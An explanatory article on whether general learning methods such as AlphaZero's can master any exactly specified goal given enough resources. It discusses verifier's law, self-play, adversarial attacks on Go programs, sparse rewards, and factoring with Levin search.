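# Whether general learning methods can optimise any formally specified objective given enough resources

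## The claim and the terms it uses

A general learning method is a training procedure that researchers apply to many tasks with little or no task-specific knowledge built in. The best-known example is the one behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Many researchers concluded from successes like this that a general learning method can master any goal people can state exactly, given enough computing power and practice. Forecasts of which work AI will take over first often start from some version of this claim. How true it is depends on what "enough" means and on which goals people can state exactly.

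### Reinforcement learning on a small grid

Most of the systems the claim is based on use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), illustrates it with a grid of 25 squares, and an online demonstration called *Gridworld* reproduces the rules. A learner moves one square at a time north, south, east or west. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is and loses one point. Other moves earn nothing, except from two squares in the top row. Any move from square A earns 10 points and sends the learner to the bottom row of the same column, and any move from square B earns 5 points and sends it two rows down.

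The learner's current square is the *state*, its move is the *action*, and the points it receives are the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action in each situation. Because rewards arrive over time, the designer needs a way to add them up, and the usual one is the discounted return:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following that policy. The expectation matters in tasks that involve chance, which the grid does not. The aim of training is to find a policy that maximises expected return.

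Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. A learner at A can collect 10 points, walk four squares north and collect them again, and this cycle is worth $10/(1-0.9^5)$, or about 24.4. A learner at B could circle between B and the square B sends it to, which is worth about 18.5, but it does better to take the 5 points once and then walk to A, which is worth about 19.4. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, circling at B is better, because it is worth 5.7 and walking to A is worth only 5.3. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, and choosing it carelessly can change which behaviour is best.

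The learner has none of this information at the start. Richard Sutton, the textbook's co-author, explained in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the learner keeps an estimate of how well things are going and adjusts its policy as that estimate rises and falls. A table of 25 estimates is enough for the grid. Chess has far too many positions for a table, so programs such as AlphaZero train a neural network to produce the estimates.

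### Exact goals and what it costs to pursue them

A formally specified objective is a goal stated so exactly that its definition alone determines its value for any candidate or behaviour. Discounted return on the grid and winning at chess both qualify. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) recommended chess as a first problem for thinking machines partly because its moves and its goal are "sharply defined". "Write a moving poem" does not qualify, because two careful readers can disagree about the same poem without either being wrong.

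An exact goal can still be hard to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of how the work of checking an answer compares with the work of finding it. A finished Sudoku takes moments to check and much longer to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose and years to test. Even if the diet's success were defined exactly, say as the death rate after ten years in a trial of a stated size, each score would take ten years to obtain. There are also exactly defined quantities that no program can compute.

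"Enough resources" therefore covers at least computation, attempts at the task, and evaluations of the objective, which are measurements of how good an attempt was. In a board game on a computer, these are nearly the same thing, because playing another game and reading off the winner both take only computing time. A robot's attempts take longer and wear out its parts, even if a camera can score them instantly. With the diet, attempts take almost no resources, but evaluating them is extremely expensive.

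DeepMind's work on proteins shows how much learning can depend on the supply of evaluations. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2024), said that finding the structure of a single protein by experiment can take years. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting those structures, started from about 170,000 that laboratories had worked out over decades, so DeepMind did not have to use computing time to produce them. Hassabis looks for three things in a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective function, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. A simulator helps because it lets a system use computation to make attempts.

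### Two readings of "enough"

On the in-principle claim, resources are finite but otherwise unlimited. On the practical claim, they stop at what people could plausibly afford.

For a problem with finitely many candidates and a reliable check, the in-principle claim is true and nearly empty. A program can list every candidate, check each one and keep the best. Shannon made the point about chess in 1950. The rules force every game to end, so a machine could "in principle" follow every line of play to its finish, work backwards, and never make a mistake. Shannon then did the arithmetic. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are some $10^{120}$ variations, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. (That is generous to the machine. The same figures give about $10^{106}$ years.)

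Testing every policy is slow even for the toy grid. Four possible moves on each of 25 squares make $4^{25}$ policies, about $10^{15}$, and testing a million a second would take about 36 years. Value iteration finds the best policy almost at once by repeatedly recalculating each square's value from the values of the squares within one move of it.

The in-principle result extends beyond finite lists. Levin search handles any problem whose answers a program can check quickly. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of length $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the time, and checks whatever each one outputs. If some program of length $l$ finds an answer, Levin search finds one too, at most about $2^l$ times more slowly. Even for a 100-bit program, that factor is about $10^{30}$.

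Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed this multiplying factor. Hutter's algorithm takes a formal definition of the problem and works through all possible proofs in order. Whenever a proof establishes that some program solves the problem within some time bound, the algorithm adds that program to a list, and it spends 80% of its effort running whichever listed program has the lowest bound so far. Its running time on an input $x$ is at most

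$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

for every program $p$ that provably solves the problem, where $t_p(x)$ is the proven bound on $p$'s running time and $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate that bound. On large enough inputs, and where the bound is quick to calculate, one fixed algorithm is thus about five times slower than the best provable method for any well-defined problem whatever. The trouble is in the constants. $c_p$ grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits puts it above $10^{300}$ steps. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous", and adds that for poorly specified problems the theorem "does not help at all".

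Neither procedure learns in the ordinary sense, and their success is no evidence for AlphaZero's method in particular. Most of the dispute is about the practical claim, specifically how far a learner can beat enumeration. That depends on whether the problem has structure to exploit. Hassabis argues that many problems do, using proteins as his example. A typical protein could take an estimated $10^{300}$ shapes, too many to try within the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold in milliseconds, so something about the energies of the different shapes must guide them. From this he conjectures that any pattern found in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". This is a bold form of the practical claim, but it covers only natural patterns, and people can deliberately construct puzzles that show no helpful structure.

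### Who has made the claim, and how far they commit themselves

The most frequently cited text is a short essay from March 2019. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In Sutton's account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of a domain into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a simpler method and far more computation. His examples are Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He identifies search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily".

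Sutton's claim is weaker than the slogan people have made of it. He compares general methods with hand-built ones and finds that the general ones win as computation gets cheaper. A method can win that comparison and still fall far short of the best possible result. All four cases also come from fields where results were easy to score or examples were plentiful. Sutton has since limited the lesson, telling Patel that it is an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" which need not hold for the next 70 years.

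Wei's version is nearer to a general law. Having observed that in the history of deep learning "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized", Wei states what he calls verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both "possible to solve" and easy to check. Verifiability breaks down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
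2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei expects any solvable problem that meets all five to fall within a few years.

The strength of the law depends on what "possible to solve" means. If it means only that a solution exists, the law is probably too strong. Take a digital lock with a random 40-digit code. A solution exists and a computer can test a guess instantly, but all wrong guesses look the same, and there are $10^{40}$ codes to try. If it means "solvable with resources someone could obtain", the law is easier to defend, but it no longer identifies those problems in advance. Wei's forecast for the next few years avoids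 this difficulty because the lock fails the fifth condition, but the law as he words it does not require that condition. Wei points out that averaging right-or-wrong scores over many examples can produce a continuous reward. This works when a system already solves some of the examples, but it does not help with a single problem on which every attempt scores zero.

His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. The pattern is real, but it comes from a selected sample. Researchers tend to build benchmarks that look difficult but attainable, and few would publish one that nobody expected progress on.

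Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came to a similar view in November 2025 by asking what a system can practise. In his post *Verifiability*, he argues that the practice environment has to be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Where a task meets these conditions, Karpathy expects training to work "extremely well", possibly beyond the level of top experts. Where it does not, progress has to come from imitation or from skills carrying over from other tasks, for which he offers only "fingers crossed". Karpathy contrasts what people can "specify" with what they can "verify", using "specify" to mean writing out the procedure step by step, as in ordinary programming. A formally specified objective, by contrast, states the goal exactly but leaves the procedure open.

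Karpathy has since added that how well models do a task also depends on whether their makers chose to train on it. Philipp Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". A domain can be verifiable and still see little progress because nobody has built a practice environment for it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the most confident statement in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). He said that only about seven things matter much in AI progress, including raw computation, the quantity and breadth of data, and an objective function that "can scale to the moon". He gave a 90% chance that AI would reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He too had some doubt about tasks that are hard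 to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, or writing a novel, although he was "almost certain" that skills would carry over to these from tasks with a clear check.

### Four questions to put to any domain

These authors disagree more about the conditions under which learning works than about whether it works. Whether the claim holds in a particular domain depends on the answers to four questions.

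1. Is the method general? AlphaFold 2 is a warning against assuming so, since Hassabis describes it as a hybrid system with evolutionary and physical constraints built into its architecture. It also matters what is supposed to be general. Patel put to Sutton an observation by the philosopher Toby Ord about MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero: DeepMind had a general framework for training, but it had to train a separate specialised player for each game. Sutton replied that a single agent for all the games had never been the ambition.

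2. Are the resources reachable? The answer can differ for computation, attempts and evaluations, and a surplus of one does not always make up for a shortage of another.

3. Does the objective match the intention? Among the verifiable tasks on which he expects fast progress, Karpathy lists "amount of time spent watching videos". A company can measure viewing time to the second, and a system can learn to increase it, whether or not the viewers are glad of it afterwards. Viewing time is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the goal people care about. Of Wei's five conditions only the fourth, low noise, guards against a bad proxy, and it is hard to confirm without some separate way of judging quality.

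4. Can anyone state the goal formally at all? There is a hypothesis, known by the phrase "reward is enough", on which maximising reward could produce every ability that people associate with intelligence, but somebody still has to supply the reward. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a simple result about when a perfect check is out of reach. A task with many acceptable answers is no obstacle, because a verifier can accept all of them. The obstacle arises when two people submit the same request and want different things. A verifier that sees only the request and the answer must give both people the same verdict, and for one of them it will be wrong.

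## Board games and video games: learning from the rules alone

DeepMind developed AlphaZero by gradually removing human knowledge from its earlier Go programs. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating recorded human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by self-play instead, improving by playing against copies of itself. It still used some facts about Go, such as that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. This isn't true in chess, because pawns only move forwards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without these aids.

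### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position $s$ and outputs a vector $\mathbf{p}$, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a number $v$. The probabilities are a quick guess at which moves are worth considering. The number $v$ estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the evaluation to a running average for each move along the path. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the exact result given by the rules instead of the network's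 evaluation.

On the way down, the search has to decide which move to follow. Silver and colleagues describe it as favouring moves with a low visit count, a high probability and a high average value. The usual formula picks the move $a$ with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that went through move $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave it. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count visits to the position and to the move. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. A move with a high $P(s,a)$ gets an early visit because of the right-hand term, but that term shrinks with each visit to the move, so after a while further visits depend mainly on $Q(s,a)$. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same formula from the opponent's side.

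To trace one move by hand, suppose the network gives the three legal moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let $c=1$, set $Q=0$ for untried moves, and start $N(s)$ at 1 because the network has already evaluated the current position once. The values in the last column are invented, and all are from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value returned |
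|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.22 | B | 0.4 |

The search tries A first because the network gives it the highest probability, but the result is poor. At the next simulation A's score is $-0.2 + 0.6\times\sqrt{2}/2$, or 0.22, while B's is $0.3\times\sqrt{2}$, or 0.42, so the search tries B, and B's results are good enough that the search keeps choosing it. A's score still rises slowly, and a longer search would soon try A again. After five simulations A has one visit, B has four and C has none, so AlphaZero would normally play B. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. It also added some random noise to the network's probabilities at the current position, so that it would occasionally try a move like C.

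### How it learns from its own games

Training starts with a network whose weights are random. AlphaZero plays both sides, runs a search at every move, and stores each position along with the share of visits that each move received. In the example those shares, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, are 0.2, 0.8 and 0. At the end of the game the rules give a result $z$, which is 1, 0 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move in the stored position. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

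$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the game's actual result. The logarithmic term pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's visit shares. The last term, with a small constant $\lambda$, keeps the weights from growing too large.

Suppose the player who chose B went on to win, and the network had estimated the position's value at 0.1. Without its last term, the loss is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for the value plus $-(0.2\ln 0.6 + 0.8\ln 0.3) = 1.07$ for the probabilities, or 1.88 in all. If training moves the value to 0.3 and the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss falls to 1.23. The next time a similar position comes up, the search tries B first and can use its remaining simulations to look further ahead.

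The process can keep improving without a teacher because a search usually picks better moves than the network would pick alone. The network can therefore improve by imitating the search, and a better network makes the next search better. The results of finished games keep the value estimates from drifting, because the rules determine those results.

Self-play also avoids the problem that defeats learning on the digital lock with a random code, where all wrong guesses look alike. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little from the results, but against a copy of itself it is as likely to win as to lose. Random chess games mostly end in draws, but occasionally one side blunders into checkmate, and these games are enough for learning to begin. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the games remain informative.

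### Results in chess, shogi and Go

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. At that scale, nine hours of chess is about five years of play on a single chip. They tested each one against the strongest program they had, which was Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and an earlier AlphaGo Zero in Go. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller set of matches a year later.

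| Game | Training (2017) | Self-play games (2017) | 100-game match, 2017 | Final matches, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% |

The training time for Go rose to 13 days in the 2018 paper. In the 2017 chess match, Stockfish had one minute per move and a gigabyte of memory for storing positions, so critics could object that it had played below its strength. In the 2018 match, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as in the computer chess championship it had won. AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

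Shannon had calculated that a complete search of chess was far out of reach. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, yet it played better than its rivals. Chess evidently has a great deal of structure that a network can learn. This is about as strong as evidence for the practical claim gets, but it shows only that AlphaZero was better than other programs, and nobody knows how far any of them is from perfect play.

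### MuZero learns its own substitute for the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules at every step, because it has to know exactly which position follows from each move. For most problems outside board games nobody can supply that. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans with three learned functions instead:

- The representation function takes what the program observes, such as an image of the board or the last few screens of a video game, and turns it into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers.
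- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position.

The search runs much as before, but uses the dynamics function in place of the rules. To train the functions, DeepMind fed the actions from stretches of recorded play through the dynamics function one after another, and adjusted all three functions together until the predicted rewards, values and probabilities matched the recorded rewards, outcomes and search results. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps with those predictions, so it does not have to resemble the board.

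MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the three board games and set a new record across 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Atari games are a different kind of test because they have no opponent of matching strength and many give points along the way. For each Atari game, MuZero trained on about 20 billion frames, which would take more than ten years to play at normal speed.

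MuZero did without the rules only when looking ahead. The games it actually played ran on a computer that enforced the rules, supplied the legal moves in the current position, and reported the result. MuZero still needed a fast and safe environment to practise in.

### What came with the rules

"Given only the rules" is a fair summary of how little chess or Go AlphaZero started with, but its designers supplied a good deal besides. Silver and colleagues list their own use of domain knowledge, and Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, add a list of assumptions that the program makes about any game. Between them, and with one obvious addition, these are the main items:

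- A perfect simulator. The search can try any move in any position and know the consequence for certain.
- Two players with opposed interests, who take turns. One side's gain is the other's loss, so a copy of the program makes a suitable opponent.
- Full information. Both players see the whole position.
- A fixed encoding. In chess the network receives 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, which include the recent positions, castling rights and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. It outputs probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. The shogi version has 11,259.
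- Tree search itself. Training determines the probabilities and values that go into the search, but people wrote the search procedure.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that DeepMind greatly overstated its case when it described its programs as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. None of the programs had learned tree search from data. The convolutional networks DeepMind used also have a built-in assumption that a local pattern means much the same wherever it appears on the board. Marcus concluded that AI researchers should study which knowledge to build in, rather than treat the smallest possible amount as the ideal.

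DeepMind's best evidence that AlphaZero is general is that it used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for chess, shogi and Go. The only adjustment was to scale the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves. Convolutional networks suit Go very well, but Silver and colleagues point out that they suit chess and shogi less well, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move and pawns behave differently on different ranks. When they replaced the encoding of moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result almost identical. Stockfish, by contrast, had hand-made measures of king safety and pawn structure, a tuned book of openings, and tables of perfect play for endings with few pieces. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

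Marcus is right that the slate was not blank. But tree search is not knowledge about chess, and something can be built in and still be general. For the claim about formally specified objectives, it matters more how far the built-in assumptions reach, and here the list is a real restriction. Very few problems outside games come with a perfect simulator and an opponent who is always at the right level. (Mathematics partly does, because a proof checker can play the simulator's part, and DeepMind built AlphaProof on that idea.)

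Goldwaser and Thielscher tried to lift most of the restrictions at once. They worked in general game playing, where a program receives the formal rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without further human help. Their version of AlphaZero generated its network automatically from the logic of the rules, so the game didn't need a board. The network also had separate outputs for each player, which allowed for games with three players, shared goals or simultaneous moves. They tested it against UCT, a standard form of tree search that evaluates positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

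Goldwaser and Thielscher's program won 49 or 50 games out of 50 against UCT at Breakthrough, a race between two rows of pawn-like pieces on a 6 by 6 board. It had practised for 400 games, which took a little over ten hours. It did noticeably worse at Connect Four, even though they had tuned its settings on that game. They explain that UCT is weaker at Breakthrough because the game has about 16 possible moves a turn, compared with seven in Connect Four, and because its random games are long. These are small games, and UCT was not the strongest program in the field. Still, the result suggests that most of AlphaZero's restrictions were chosen for convenience. Goldwaser and Thielscher removed all of them except the need for exact rules.

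### Hidden information and human replays

Hidden information is harder to handle because it changes what good play is. If a poker player bets on every strong hand and folds every weak one, opponents can soon infer the player's hand from the betting. The best strategy is to bluff at random, with the right frequencies, so no single move is best and the value of a position depends on what the opponent believes.

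Plain self-play can go wrong here, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. If the current program plays mostly rock, the next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but none is better than the first. The strategy that no one can exploit is to choose each option with probability one third, but it has no advantage against any opponent, so training a program to win more often doesn't push it towards that strategy.

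Researchers have found ways round this, such as averaging over past strategies or penalising quick changes of strategy. Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. It learned by self-play, without human games or tree search. Programs can therefore reach superhuman or near-superhuman play despite hidden information. This supports the generality of reinforcement learning through self-play, but it counts against the generality of AlphaZero's particular algorithm, which neither program used.

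AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, needed more help. Players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. They have about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. A learner that starts with random actions will almost never build a working economy or win a battle, so it would have few useful results to learn from, even when playing against a copy of itself.

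Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by training AlphaStar to imitate nearly a million recorded human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8%, though this stage still penalised it for straying too far from human play. Versions that learned without human data were much weaker. To prevent the rock-paper-scissors problem, DeepMind trained a league of programs, including "exploiters" whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the main ones. AlphaStar did not learn from the rules alone, and nobody has measured how much practice the human replays saved.

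### A weak player that beats superhuman ones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that such an exploiter is needed in Go too, contrary to what people had assumed. They trained a program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, rewarding it only for winning. KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does and is far stronger than any human. The adversary eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

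The adversary beats KataGo without playing Go well, and ordinary amateurs can beat the adversary. In its most effective attack, it lets KataGo form a large ring around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never played. It is simple enough that human experts have learned it and can consistently beat these programs without a computer's help.

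KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This is again a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, though in theory it should be avoidable in a game with full information. Go has an optimal strategy that no opponent can improve on, and a program that loses 97% of its games to such a weak player is far from it. The likely explanation is that copies of KataGo rarely build large rings against each other, so its value estimates for those positions had been corrected little, and the search relied on those faulty estimates. The stated objective was to win at Go, but training measured how often the program beat recent versions of itself, and for most purposes the two are so close that nobody had noticed the difference.

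Defences have had limited success. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried training on hand-built positions, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, the architecture used in language models. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

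Despite this, the claim holds in principle, since a search with unlimited simulations would detect the danger in time, but it needs qualifying in practice. DeepMind had the resources to produce play that beats every human champion, but no one has yet achieved play that beats every possible opponent, even for an exact goal on a small board with a perfect simulator. How much that matters depends on whether anyone is looking for the weakness. A chess student practising against AlphaZero would never find it, whereas a company that uses a similar program to block fraud could expect fraudsters to search for weaknesses.

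### General language models at games

The large language models of 2026 are in one respect more general than AlphaZero's players, which were trained separately for each game, because a single model can attempt any game that someone describes to it. Its training data usually includes a great deal of text about the game.

Epoch AI, a research group, measures this with SpireClimb, a benchmark based on Slay the Spire. In this single-player game, the player climbs a tower, fights monsters with a deck of cards, and chooses new cards along the way. Chance affects almost everything, and the models have to play by clicking on a screen, as a person would. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models could barely beat the game a few months earlier. In the October results, published in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its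 runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it won 17%, the related GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, and the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%.

Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old, so the models might have learned from players' advice. To check, the researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, and top humans win about 95%. Familiarity with the original therefore cannot explain all of the models' skill.

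In *Amber Eye*, the hobbyist 8e9f describes applying AlphaZero's method to the same game, Slay the Spire. The engine started with almost no knowledge of the game's mechanics and trained for about a month on a desktop computer, playing about 13.8 million games, or more than five a second. Playing one of the game's characters at the hardest level, it won 90 of 100 runs. That sample is too small to rank it above the best humans, and Epoch's test conditions may differ, but neither caveat is likely to explain the gap between 90% and 20%. Slay the Spire has chance events, hidden cards and no second player, so AlphaZero's method evidently works on some games very different from those it was first used on. It needed a very fast way of playing the game, which the language models lacked because they played by clicking through a screen.

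With more help, language models can finish very long games. NetHack, first released in 1987, is a dungeon game in which a single mistake can end a run of many hours. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra won it in September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. In January, Kenny had been hand-writing the software that connects models to the game, and the models had struggled. This time Astra wrote that software itself. It was also allowed to consult the game's source code, which states the rules completely.

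Models do worse when they have to turn their knowledge into a fast-acting program. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of the game AlphaStar played. Astra's programs ranked first among the models' programs, but won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against strong opponents during the hour.

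Language models have differed most from AlphaZero in how little they improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game of wilderness exploration. The models had the full rulebook, a score out of 21 to maximise, and up to 30 playthroughs to take notes and improve. Their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 that an experienced human reached. They tried few decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score. A guide written by an experienced player added only two to three and a half points. Epoch AI concluded that even with a concrete metric, AI systems "cannot always optimize their way toward it."

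That finding held for only a few months. After the release of Astra, Epoch AI observed average scores above the median human's and occasional scores at the level of top players. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then became the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. AlphaZero, by contrast, played 44 million games to learn chess, though it started without even a description of a good move.

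## Factoring large numbers: a perfect specification with no partial credit

AlphaZero could learn from its first games of self-play because a beginner can beat a copy of itself. Factoring offers no such early feedback. The task is to find the prime numbers that multiply to give a stated number. This goal is exact, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying. RSA, an encryption system that protects much of the internet, depends on the task being hard. Each RSA key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can break the key.

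### What a wrong guess reveals

Suppose a learner has to factor 8,633 and tries 83 × 104. The product, 8,632, is only one short, but knowing this doesn't help the learner find the prime factors, 89 and 97. A learner that adjusted its guesses to bring the product closer to 8,633 would collect many such near misses without making progress.

Factoring is the basis of an objection to verifier's law, Wei's claim that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. If easy checking were enough, training a model against a factoring checker for long enough should produce a model that can factor any number. The objection is that a learner also needs feedback that shows progress. In chess or programming, it can compare two imperfect attempts and learn from the difference, but a factoring checker rejects all wrong answers equally. If so, a verifier's usefulness in training depends on how much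 information its verdicts carry, and even a perfect verifier could be useless for training.

The digital lock with a random code shows how much partial credit matters. If the code has $n$ binary digits and the lock responds only to the full code, opening it can take up to $2^n$ tries. If the lock also shows how many digits are right, the learner can start with all zeros, flip one digit at a time, and keep each flip that raises the count. This takes at most $n+1$ tries.

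| Digits in the code | Most tries needed, full code only | Most tries needed, count of correct digits shown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 100 | about $1.27\times10^{30}$ | 101 |

A computer could try every combination on the 20-digit lock in a moment. At a billion tries a second, the 100-digit lock would take about 40 trillion years.

A reward that is almost always zero is called a sparse reward, and its effect on reinforcement learning is easy to see in one of the simplest training rules. After an attempt $a$, the rule changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

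$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

$R$ is the reward for the attempt, $b$ is the average reward of recent attempts, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction that makes the same attempt more likely. If every attempt so far has scored zero, $R$ and $b$ are both zero, and so is the change. If a learner enters random codes, each batch of 1,000 has about one chance in 1,000 of opening the 20-digit lock. With 100 digits the chance is about one in $10^{27}$, so in practice the policy never changes. Designers often address sparse rewards by adding points for intermediate steps, but they have to know which steps count as progress.

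Unlike the code of a lock, the factors of a number can be calculated without guessing, because the number fully determines them. Nothing on the outside of a lock depends on its code, so no amount of computation can replace trying codes. The difficulty in factoring is to find a program that calculates the factors fast enough.

### Searching through programs instead of answers

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, looks for such a program by sharing its time among all possible programs. It does this in phases, and in phase $k$ each program of length $l$ up to $k$ bits runs for $2^{k-l}$ steps. If one of them needs $t$ steps to produce a correct answer and have it checked, then Levin search succeeds within about

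$$4\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t$$

steps. The bound follows from adding up the phases. Levin chose a programming language in which the programs' shares of the time add up to at most one, so phase $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps. The successful program gets its $t$ steps in the first phase where $2^{k-l}$ is at least $t$, and in that phase $2^k$ is less than $2\cdot2^l\cdot t$. All the earlier phases together take less time than the last one can, which at most doubles the total.

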